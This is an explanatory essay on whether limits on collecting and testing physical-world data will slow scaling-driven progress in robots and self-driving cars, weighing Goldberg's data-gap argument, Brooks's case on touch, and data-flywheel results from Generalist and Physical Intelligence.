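# Will physical-world data and real-time testing limit how fast scaling improves robots and self-driving cars?

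## How robots and self-driving cars learn, are tested and earn money

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a driverless taxi, a humanoid robot or a robot arm that sorts parcels. Like chatbot developers, developers of embodied AI increasingly train a large neural network on many examples and expect it to improve as they add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Adding more of these is called scaling. It improved language models very quickly, and a number of companies are betting that it will do the same for embodied AI.

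Scaling might improve robots more slowly than it improved language models, which could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), and the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion. The engineering writer Brian Potter cites both figures in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Nobody has a comparable stock of recorded movement. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks holds 3,500 hours, less than two years of one person's full-time work, according to *Robot startups are trying everything*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Language models are also easier to test and sell, because a developer can give a chatbot thousands of test questions at once and sell it over the internet without building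 a machine for each customer.

### What a robot learns from

*π∗0.6*, a paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that folds T-shirts at a table with two six-jointed arms. Each arm has a simple gripper and a wrist camera, and a third camera sits between the arms. A person usually first has to show such a robot how to fold by teleoperation, which means controlling it remotely while it records. At the Japanese robot maker FANUC, the operator moves a "leader" arm, and a "follower" arm repeats the motion on the real shirt while the cameras record. Staff then label the recording with a phrase such as "fold the clothes".

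One such recording yields thousands of training examples. Each example pairs what the robot sensed at one moment with what it did next. On the Physical Intelligence setup the inputs are three camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and the instruction in words. The target is the next stretch of movement. Commands go to the arms 50 times a second, so a fold that uses up the 200 seconds allowed contains 10,000 time steps, and each command consists of 14 numbers (twelve joint angles and two gripper settings). In the notation of Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, the trained model is a policy

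$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ stands for the images, instruction and joint positions at time $t$, and $A_t$ for a chunk of the next several movements. Predicting a chunk at a time helps because small errors then have fewer chances to pile up.

Hours of data are a rough measure of how much a robot can learn from them, because ten thousand examples can all show the same shirt on the same table in the same light. Google trained RT-1, an early large robot policy, on about 130,000 real episodes, and tests that removed parts of this data showed that variety mattered more than volume.

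The simplest use of these examples is imitation learning. The model sees the inputs and predicts the next movement. The training program compares the prediction with what the person did, adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. A language model learns to predict the next word in much the same way. A policy trained this way performs at best as well as its demonstrator, and if it drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, it ends up in situations that nobody demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. Demonstrators are also often not very good. Potter points out that teleoperators usually cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy, and that only part of what they record is useful.

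In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task, something scores the result, and training makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. Amin and colleagues subtracted one point for every time step and a large penalty for failure, with no further deduction for success. A second network learns to predict the score still to come from any moment in an attempt. The training program compares that prediction with what followed, and marks each movement "positive" if it helped or "negative" if it didn't. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with these marks attached, and the engineers then set it to produce movements of the positive kind.

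For T-shirts and shorts, they ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots. The success rate was above 90% after one round, and finished folds per hour rose by about half over both rounds. At 200 seconds per attempt, a round takes at most 17 robot-hours, or only a little over four hours on each machine, but people still had to judge every attempt and put the laundry back for the next one. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Shanghai AI Lab project, reports a similar result on four other tasks, with success rising from about 30% to about 90% within 200 physical attempts.

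Both results began with policies that already succeeded some of the time. Without some initial success, trial and error has nothing to reinforce. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer a nail. The robot never learned when it was scored only on the final result. It learned in 50 hours of training when it got extra points for partial steps, such as picking up the hammer, and in about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. This is why developers usually train a policy to imitate demonstrations first and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

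Driving fits the same scheme, with steering and speed in place of joint angles. Cars have one large advantage because people already drive them. An ordinary car with sensors can record a driver's actions on the car's own controls during everyday trips, without a teleoperation rig.

### Where the examples come from

Most of the new manipulation policies are vision-language-action models. Their developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output movements, so it can recognize a shirt and interpret the word "fold" from the start. This saves some robot data, though perhaps less than one would hope. Kadam and Parsa report that, in tests of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and other places helped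 considerably more than web data when the robot worked in unfamiliar homes.

Movement data comes from several sources. Teleoperation data matches the robot's body exactly, but every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. Physical Intelligence's first general policy used about 10,000 hours of it. Wearable capture needs no robot, because it records people working with handheld grippers, gloves or similar devices. Generalist's *GEN-1* model, announced in April 2026, learned from half a million hours of this data. Egocentric video, filmed from the worker's point of view, is even cheaper to collect, and one recent version of Nvidia's GR00T robot model used 20,000 hours of it. Online video exists in huge quantities, but most of it lacks the three-dimensional movement labels that robots need, as *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains. Simulation replaces the robot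 and its surroundings with computed physics. Finally, robots already at work can record what they do.

### Why an hour of experience takes an hour

Cloth falls and traffic lights change at their own pace. Running the motors faster doesn't get round this, because it changes the task: Generalist notes that at higher speeds friction behaves differently, images blur and the robot has less time to react. A recording of a slow fold played at double speed is not a recording of a fast fold. So the amount of physical data a company collects in a day is simply

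$$\text{hours of data per day} = \text{machines} \times \text{hours each one works}$$

with people wearing recording devices in place of machines where the company uses them. No machine can work more than 24 hours a day, so beyond that point more data per day means more machines or more people. Yuke Zhu, in *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, a 2024 talk, put it this way: teleoperated data grows linearly with time, money and human effort.

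Ambi Robotics, which builds parcel-sorting machines, gathered 22 years of robot data in four calendar years, according to its co-founder Ken Goldberg (2025) in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. That is equivalent to five or six machines running without a break. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported collecting over 10,000 new hours of recordings a week, which would take about 250 people recording full time. Generalist's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, in a day. Collecting that much would take about six weeks at the reported rate.

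Real-time testing mostly doesn't limit software, because programs can run in parallel and faster than real time. Simulated robots can too. The humanoid robot maker Figure reported simulating years of walking practice in a few hours, and the resulting policy then walked on the physical robot. Simulation works less well for handling objects, because simulators model friction and contact imperfectly, and a policy that succeeds in the simulator may fail on the real machine. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap.

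How much the arithmetic matters depends on how much data a given improvement takes, and that is what a scaling law describes. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, computation or parameters used. For data, Generalist fitted the form

$$L(D) = (D_c / D)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting the next movement on some task, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in the broad first stage of training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data divides the error by $2^{\alpha}$, whatever the starting amount. Halving the error would take four times as much data if $\alpha$ were 0.5, and about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1.

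Under this form, equal proportional gains need repeated doublings of the data, and at a steady collection rate each doubling takes as long as all the collecting before it. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025. At 10,000 hours a week, the next doubling takes 27 weeks and the one after that takes about a year. By April 2026 the company had passed half a million hours, roughly as expected from the November rate. To keep the doublings evenly spaced, the number of machines or people collecting data must grow exponentially until someone finds a way to learn more from each hour.

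### Collecting, testing and paying

Developers have to collect data in the physical world and test the systems they train, and someone has to fund the work until it brings in revenue. Removing one of these constraints does not remove the others.

Testing is slow for the same reason that collecting data is slow, and it gets slower as a policy improves, because rarer failures take more trials to measure. Generalist showed its robot folding T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. Even if nobody picked this run out of many and the folds were independent, 86 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a policy that fails about one time in thirty. Showing that it fails less than one time in a thousand would take about 3,000 folds without a failure. If engineers then retrain the policy, the old trials no longer exactly measure the new policy's failure rate. The problem is worse for cars,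 because the failures that matter are crashes, which are far rarer than dropped shirts and do far more damage when they happen in testing.

Funding is a constraint because the machines cost money long before they earn any. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI, in which robots at work would supply good data but need a fair amount of data before anyone will put them to work. Until then, companies pay for data in other ways. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. It planned to record the work with cameras in the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies.

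Companies have begun to earn revenue in several ways. Ambi's machines sort parcels for postal and warehouse operators. In October 2026, almost two years after publishing its first general policy, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its models and run them on their own robots. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, earn fares, but until a company can remove the safety driver, it pays for both the driver and the unfinished technology. Driverless cars still need some human labour. According to Goldberg, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has staff who log in remotely to help when a car meets something unfamiliar.

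### What it would mean for these constraints to bound progress

People who say that physical data will "bound" robotics can mean three things. The strongest claim is that there is a permanent ceiling. This claim adds a constant to the scaling law, $L(D) = E + (D_c/D)^{\alpha}$, and holds that $E$ is too high for useful work, however much data is collected. A weaker claim is that the error keeps falling, but only as fast as fleets, recording crews and test programmes can grow. The weakest is that robotics is delayed once, by months or years, while somebody gathers the missing data, and then advances as quickly as it would have anyway.

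Researchers disagree about how long a shortage of data will hold robots back. Even Goldberg, a prominent voice on that shortage, expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he questions how soon. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that 1,000 people recording themselves at a given job would produce 300 years of experience in four months. If that were enough for an algorithm to learn the job, collecting the data would only cause a delay. But today's algorithms need far more data than a person does to acquire a skill, so 300 years of experience may not be enough.

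Researchers and companies disagree about what will limit progress. Goldberg, who teaches robotics at Berkeley, expects a shortage of physical data to keep general-purpose robots away for a long time (his well-known figure is 100,000 years at 2025 rates of collection) unless conventional engineering gets robots into useful work first. Generalist says large-scale collection has already ended the shortage, and companies with working fleets expect their robots to supply much of the data they need next. Forethought expects automated AI research to find algorithms that learn from as little data as people do. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that reliability is the hard part, because each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as the one before.

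## The view that a shortage of physical data will hold robots back

Ken Goldberg accepts much of the case for scaling. His August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics* discusses *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that general methods given more data and computation keep overtaking methods researchers design by hand. Goldberg disputes only how soon this trend will produce general-purpose robots. In an interview published a week later, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years or even ten. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that March that the wait would be a few years, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

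### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg starts with the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. He asks how long one person would need to read and view all of it, and gets about 100,000 years, using a conversion that Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence posted on X in 2024. A rough check on text alone gives a similar answer. The biggest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 333 tokens a minute, so 15 trillion tokens would take

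$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{333 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 86{,}000 \text{ years}$$

with no breaks for sleep.

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots working in parallel had produced it in under a year. At one year of data per year, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's training data would take 100,000 years to collect.

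Goldberg then considers three ways to speed this up. He says teleoperation, which he likens to puppeteering, is too slow. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Online video is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube alone, but he does not expect anyone to recover precise three-dimensional movements from it in the foreseeable future.

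### How much of the figure survives

The figure depends on the assumptions that people will keep collecting robot data at the 2025 rate and that robots need as much data as language models, measured in years of human time.

The assumption of a constant rate was out of date within months. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week comes to about 59 years of data per year, which alone would cut the wait to 1,700 years. By September 2026, Goldberg put the total for all of robotics at between 10 and 100 years of data (Scallan, 2026, *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*). His 2025 figure covered only the largest single dataset, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but this is still a lot of growth for one year.

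In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, robotics researcher Chris Paxton estimated how long a larger fleet would take to collect enough data. He chose a smaller target, the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 2, and assumed a robot would collect only ten useful tokens a second, because one camera frame looks much like the next. A single robot running nonstop would need over 6,000 years. Paxton multiplied by ten to allow for downtime and dull stretches, then rounded up to 70,000 years. At that rate, 1,000 robots would need 70 years. He then assumed each year of robot data could be combined with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, divided by ten twice, and got 0.7 years.

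Reaching the factor of 1,000 mostly takes money (Paxton guessed a billion dollars), though the robots would also need varied work to record. The factor of 100 is much less certain, because he says he is assuming that the benefits of simulation and video multiply. If they only add, each year of robot data becomes 21 years of data in all, and the wait is a little over three years. If the hard part of robotics is contact between the gripper and the world, as Goldberg thinks, neither source may help much, and the wait stays closer to 70 years.

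Collecting data has also become cheaper. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton credits much of this to ALOHA, a set of low-cost arms for teleoperation, and UMI, a handheld gripper for wearable capture. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a bit over $30,000, about what one research arm used to cost.

The amount of data required is harder to estimate, and estimates could be too high or too low. Goldberg suspects that robots need more data than language models do. He argued in a June 2026 talk that text is a one-dimensional string of tokens, while a humanoid with dexterous hands has more than 50 joint movements to control. But the requirement could also be lower than estimated, since a person could read all of GPT-3's training text in under 2,000 years and most new robot policies already draw on web data. Reading time is also an odd way to measure data. According to Scientific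 American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared raw quantities of data instead and found that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more than the largest language models. By that measure, a few years of video is a huge dataset, though a repetitive one.

Of the two assumptions, the constant rate matters more. Suppose that collectors record one year of data in the first year and double their pace every year after that:

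| Data that robots need | Wait at a constant one year of data per year | Wait if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 years | 100,000 years | 17 years |
| 10 million years | 10 million years | 23 years |

Assuming that robot data doubles every year, rather than growing at a constant rate, brings forward the date when robots will have enough by tens of thousands of years, whereas a hundredfold error in how much data they need then shifts that date by only six or seven years. Goldberg's figure is therefore a poor forecast, and is best read as a measure of how far behind robotics was in 2025.

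Doubling is expensive, though. In the last of those 17 years, collectors would have to record about 65,000 years of data, which is full-time work for nearly 300,000 people. Someone would have to pay those people or find robots that earn enough to cover their own costs.

### Putting robots to work before they are general

Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots that customers already pay for. Thousands of robots work in factories around the clock, but their owners save little of the data the robots record, partly because a welding robot repeats nearly the same motion all day. A general-purpose robot would encounter plenty of variety, but it doesn't exist yet. So he would start with jobs where the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, and then move to related skills.

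Customers will only keep a robot that is fast and reliable, so Goldberg combines learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". This includes inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a gripper in a chosen place, and Kalman filters, which estimate a position from noisy sensor readings. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately. Geometric calculations also work in new positions without new recordings. A calculation that works at one end of a table needs only a change of coordinates to work at the other, whereas a learned policy may need examples from both ends.

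Goldberg's main example is his own company, Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted over 100 million parcels while gathering their 22 years of data. If those years count running time, each machine handled about 500 parcels an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, so the failure rate is below 1%. That is good enough for a warehouse, where people step in when a package is dropped. Ambi has also used the data to help its machines stack parcels, a very different skill from sorting them.

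By Goldberg's own measure, however, 22 years is about 0.02% of the data robots lack, and all of it comes from handling parcels. Ambi is good evidence that robots can earn money while they record data, but much weaker evidence that such data will add up to general skill. At Ambi's average pace, collecting the full 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. Closing the gap this way would require far larger fleets doing many more kinds of work, with each job making the next one easier to learn. Goldberg calls this loop a data flywheel.

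He offered driving as further evidence in June 2026, at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the field's main research meeting. Leiphone's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, a Chinese account of the talk, reports his estimate that Tesla has about 9 billion miles of driving data, roughly 50 times as much as Waymo. It also reports him saying that Waymo does better on measures such as how often a human has to take over, and that Waymo staff told him their system still contains a lot of conventional engineering. The comparison shows that more data doesn't guarantee better performance, but it doesn't establish that engineering made the difference, because Waymo's cars also carry lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), as Goldberg acknowledged, and they work only in areas that the company has chosen.

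In the same talk, Goldberg discussed the variety of tasks in Open X-Embodiment, a project he co-authored that pooled robot data from many laboratories and counted 160,000 tasks. The most common words in the task descriptions were "pick", "move" and "push", and he said most of the tasks amount to picking up one object and putting it on another.

The obvious drawback of conventional engineering is that engineers have to repeat it for each application. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026), Goldberg said to expect steady progress from one application to the next, with no sudden leap from scaling data. By June he had proposed a way to speed this up, in the abstract of his talk in ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026). AI coding agents would write the robot's control program, combining engineered skills with learned policies and using a vision-language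 model to interpret the camera images. People could read and check the program, which they can't do with a large neural network. If this works outside the laboratory, progress by application could become much faster than Goldberg's 2025 editorial suggests, without waiting for more physical data.

### Roboticists debate whether data is enough

Goldberg had moderated a debate on this question at the previous year's conference, in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, alongside Goldberg's editorial. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports who said what.

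Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for relying on data. Rus said that equations describe controlled settings well but fail outside them, and that nobody can write a first-principles model of folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that cores and slices apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across many tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behavior programmers used to have to code by hand.

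Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended models based on mathematics and physics. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don’t," Kaelbling said. Billard argued that real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks is endless, so scaling without built-in structure produces brittle robots. Park added that knowing the physics helps researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine learning from data with physics-based models. He described robots that had learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a model that included some physics could anticipate.

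The disagreement is mostly about situations that the training data doesn't contain. Tedrake's apple example is evidence that robots can learn to recover from mistakes without anyone programming the recovery. But apples slip often, so almost any large set of demonstrations will include it happening. Kaelbling worries about failures too rare to appear in the data, and success with apples is little evidence that robots can handle those. Tedrake thought that robotics would probably need both data and models, and that solving it might take decades. He also said that robots need sensors for force and touch.

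### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks robots' lack of a sense of touch matters more than the shortage of hours of training data. Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in humanoids arriving late. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, criticizes Tesla and Figure, which had both announced that they would train humanoids on video of people working. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

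His argument begins with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. All three learn from huge datasets, but engineers first put the data into a form that suits the problem. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. The image networks that became dominant in 2012 apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive words and parts of words, which writing had already separated out. In all three cases people had long known how to record the signal and send it to someone else who could understand it, but nobody has done this for touch.

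Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

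This would explain why robots fold so much laundry. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says that folding towels and T-shirts requires little force at the wrist, only an open-and-close grip, and precision of one to three centimetres. A camera can also show whether the grip has worked. Success at folding shirts may therefore be weak evidence that robots can handle buttons or keys.

Brooks in effect claims that $E$, the error that no amount of data removes, is high for data from cameras alone. If he's right, much of the data companies are now buying won't help robots become dexterous.

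The match films support a weaker claim than this. The woman did light the match, but she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, and a lifetime of practice, so the films can't show what a robot with cameras alone could learn. They do suggest that losing the sense of touch makes such tasks much slower, which matters commercially. Brooks also simplifies the history. Many newer image models drop most of the structure borrowed from the visual cortex and learn it from larger datasets instead, as Sutton would have predicted.

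The argument also does not apply to all robot data. Rus's laboratory records fingertip pressure and muscle movement while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. Brooks himself praises an MIT device in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches. If robots turn out to need recordings like these, collection would have to start again from a small base, but it could then grow like collection of any other data.

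Brooks expects robots to gain dexterity slowly. In 2025 he wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) says that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept to his old forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030. He also dismissed videos of humanoids doing housework as theatre, filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people. By his own scoring, his 2018 predictions have been slightly too optimistic overall. In August he argued for patience more generally in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, because new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations.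 That estimate reflects how fast people have worked, and could be a poor guide if AI takes over much of the research.

### What robot makers said in 2026

Companies that would gain from a quick end to the shortage were also complaining about it in 2026. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoids that year, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, told Lichtenberg that physical AI was still far behind digital AI because it lacked data. In China, Yicai's *机器人为什么还不够聪明* (2026) reported that the industry was short of data, not funding, and put the gap at up to 100 million times. That is a thousand times Goldberg's original ratio, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on what one counts.

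At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Yao Maoqing of the humanoid maker AgiBot said that the supply of physical-world data was far from adequate compared with what language models had. *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) reports that Yao saw this as a bottleneck for world models, which learn to predict what will happen next and which he expects future humanoids to rely on. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Ace Robotics, was more concerned about where the data would come from. He said that companies have plenty of human demonstrations, but that these only help if engineers design the robot's body and the collection method together. He also said that too few robots were working yet in the real settings that produce the data.

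## The view that larger collection and working robots will end the shortage

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine said he would rather ask how much data a robot needs before it can start doing work that people want done than how much it needs in total. Once it starts, he argued, it collects more data as it works. He accepted that robots probably need as much experience as language models did, but said that nobody knows. Levine teaches at Berkeley, like Goldberg, and co-founded Physical Intelligence, so he has a commercial interest in robots becoming useful soon.

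Goldberg also wants working robots to collect the data, but he would rely partly on conventional engineering to make the first ones good enough to sell. Levine's company and Generalist each train a general model on varied experience, so that each new task needs only a little more data. If that works, robots could enter many kinds of jobs early, without engineers having to start over for each one.

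Levine is therefore much more optimistic than Goldberg. He hoped that robots would do something useful for real customers within one or two years, and his median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years.

### How the data flywheel works

In a data flywheel, a company trains a policy that is good enough for some job, and customers put robots to work with it. The robots record what they do, the company trains a better policy on the recordings, and the better policy attracts more customers or can do more jobs. The useful data from one year of this is roughly

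$$\text{useful hours} = N \times h \times k \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of robots at work, $h$ is the hours each one works, $k$ is the share of those hours that the company keeps and may train on, and $s$ is the share that can still teach the policy something.

If any of these is close to zero, the loop stalls. $N$ stays small until the robot is worth deploying, which is the chicken-and-egg problem that Pathak described. Levine says that a company can start earlier if it defines the job more narrowly. Goldberg pointed out that $k$ is low in most factories today. The value of $s$ depends on how much the work varies and on the training method. Plain imitation can't use a failed attempt, because copying it would teach the robot to fail. Better policies also have to lead to more robots being deployed, or $N$ stops growing.

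Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Levine answered that perception is far better now, and that mistakes in handling objects are easier to recover from than mistakes in driving. Most parents would let a child wash dishes unsupervised, but nobody would let a child learn to drive that way. A robot that crumples a shirt can try again, and the recording shows both the mistake and the correction. People working next to a robot also have a reason to help it. While developing π0.5, Physical Intelligence found that once the model was fairly competent, staff could improve it by telling it what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink.

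### Learning a task from an hour of robot data

Generalist's GEN-1 tests whether a general model really needs little data for each new task. Its half a million hours of wearable recordings included no robot data. To teach it a task, Generalist added about one hour of robot data, from which the model also had to learn to control the robot. On three tasks the company compared GEN-1 with GEN-0, its model from November 2025, and with a copy of GEN-0 that had skipped the broad first stage of training. The success rates were:

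| Task | GEN-0 without broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is good evidence that recordings of people help robots, because the two models differ mainly in the broad training. More data may account for only part of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because Generalist also used more computation and added reinforcement learning, corrections from people and new techniques for running the model.

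Generalist doesn't report how many trials are behind these percentages, but it does report unbroken streaks. GEN-1 serviced robot vacuums more than 200 times, folded 200 boxes, packed 100 phones, packed blocks 1,800 times and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour, all without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would get through 200 attempts without a failure only about 13% of the time, so either the true rates are somewhat higher or Generalist chose good runs to show. The block-packing streak is the most impressive, because if nobody selected that run, the failure rate is probably below one in 600.

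GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as GEN-0. At that speed, a 1% failure rate means up to three failures an hour, which a warehouse can tolerate if someone is nearby. Generalist says GEN-1 falls short of 99% success on some other tasks the company has tried, and that some jobs need more reliability or speed than GEN-1 has. The company also says that GEN-1 sometimes recovers from trouble in ways nobody taught it, but that a customer may not want a robot to invent its own way of doing the job.

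In August 2026 Generalist reduced the data needed for a new task much further. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a task immediately after being shown one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten simple tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% after a very brief round of training on five minutes of demonstrations per task (about 50 demonstrations).

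These success rates are too low for most paid work, the tasks are short, and Generalist says skills learned from a single demonstration break more easily than trained ones. But learning from a demonstration makes it easier to start a robot on a new task. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that a demonstration also specifies a task more exactly than words can. The instruction "Put away the groceries" leaves out where the milk goes. If customers could show a robot a new job and get a passable first attempt, they could put robots into many more kinds of work, which the flywheel depends on.

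### Unseen tasks and an unfamiliar robot

Levine gave Patel another reason to expect each new task to need less data. A language model can combine things it learned separately. It can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, although people use that alphabet almost entirely to show how single words are pronounced. Levine expected robots to do the same once their training data was varied enough, and he had seen small signs of it. One of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and put the second back in the bin when it got in the way. As far as Levine knew, nobody had set out to teach the robot to do this.

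*π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, April 2026) tested this on a harder task. Staff asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which they had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the task but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Without having to teleoperate the robot, the engineers then used several of these coaching sessions to train a second model to produce the step-by-step instructions. With that model's instructions, the robot did the task without a person, considerably better than on its first attempt.

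The model had some exposure to air fryers in training. After a long search of the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing one and some related data from a public dataset. The model probably combined these with what it had learned from web images. This is still generalization, though modest, and the model needed patient teaching to complete the task.

The company also had π0.7 fold laundry with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are larger and heavier than the arms in its folding data. The model's training data included these arms doing other tasks, but never folding anything. π0.7 succeeded as often as expert teleoperators who averaged 375 hours of experience on other robots but were folding with these arms for the first time. The result still matters for the flywheel because, if skills transfer between robots, a company can pool data from many kinds of machine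 and keep using some of its old data when it replaces its hardware.

π0.7 can also learn from bad recordings. During training, each recording comes with labels for its speed and quality, so a clumsy attempt teaches the model what clumsy attempts look like, and the engineers then ask for fast, high-quality movement. Using this method, they trained π0.7 on the practice attempts of earlier specialist models that folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes. The single general model matched the specialists' success rates. What a robot learns by practising one job can therefore go back into the model that all the robots share.

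### Robots at customers' sites

Those specialists were versions of π∗0.6, which Physical Intelligence trained with corrections as well as practice. When the robot made a mistake, an expert took over by teleoperation and showed it how to recover, something ordinary demonstrations rarely show. Corrections work less well for subtle errors. A robot may fail to lock the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the handle badly several seconds earlier, and a person may step in too late to correct the grip. Practice with reinforcement learning can trace the failure back to the grip.

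With both methods, the robot made more than twice as many successful espresso drinks per hour. Amin and colleagues had it make drinks for 13 hours. Another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a working factory. These were long demonstrations, but a company could still lose money on robots that performed this well.

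*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (February 2026) gives figures from two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models on their own robots for paid work. Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. If the percentage is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. By this standard, Levine's hope of useful robots within one or two years came true in months, at least for a narrow job with human help.

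Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. To test whether data from working robots improves the next model, Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.6 with Weave's recordings in the broad first stage and one without. Remote staff had to step in half as often per load of laundry when the robot used the version trained with the recordings, and the robot had 42% fewer episodes of repeatedly missing its grasp. Ultra's robots also packed more items per hour when the model's broad training included Ultra's data.

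So data from deployed robots improves the robots that collected it. Neither comparison tests whether data from Weave's laundry robots helps Ultra's robots pack orders, and a flywheel for general-purpose robots needs that kind of transfer between tasks. The π0.7 results make such transfer plausible, but the model was trained on many data sources, including recordings that Physical Intelligence collected on purpose.

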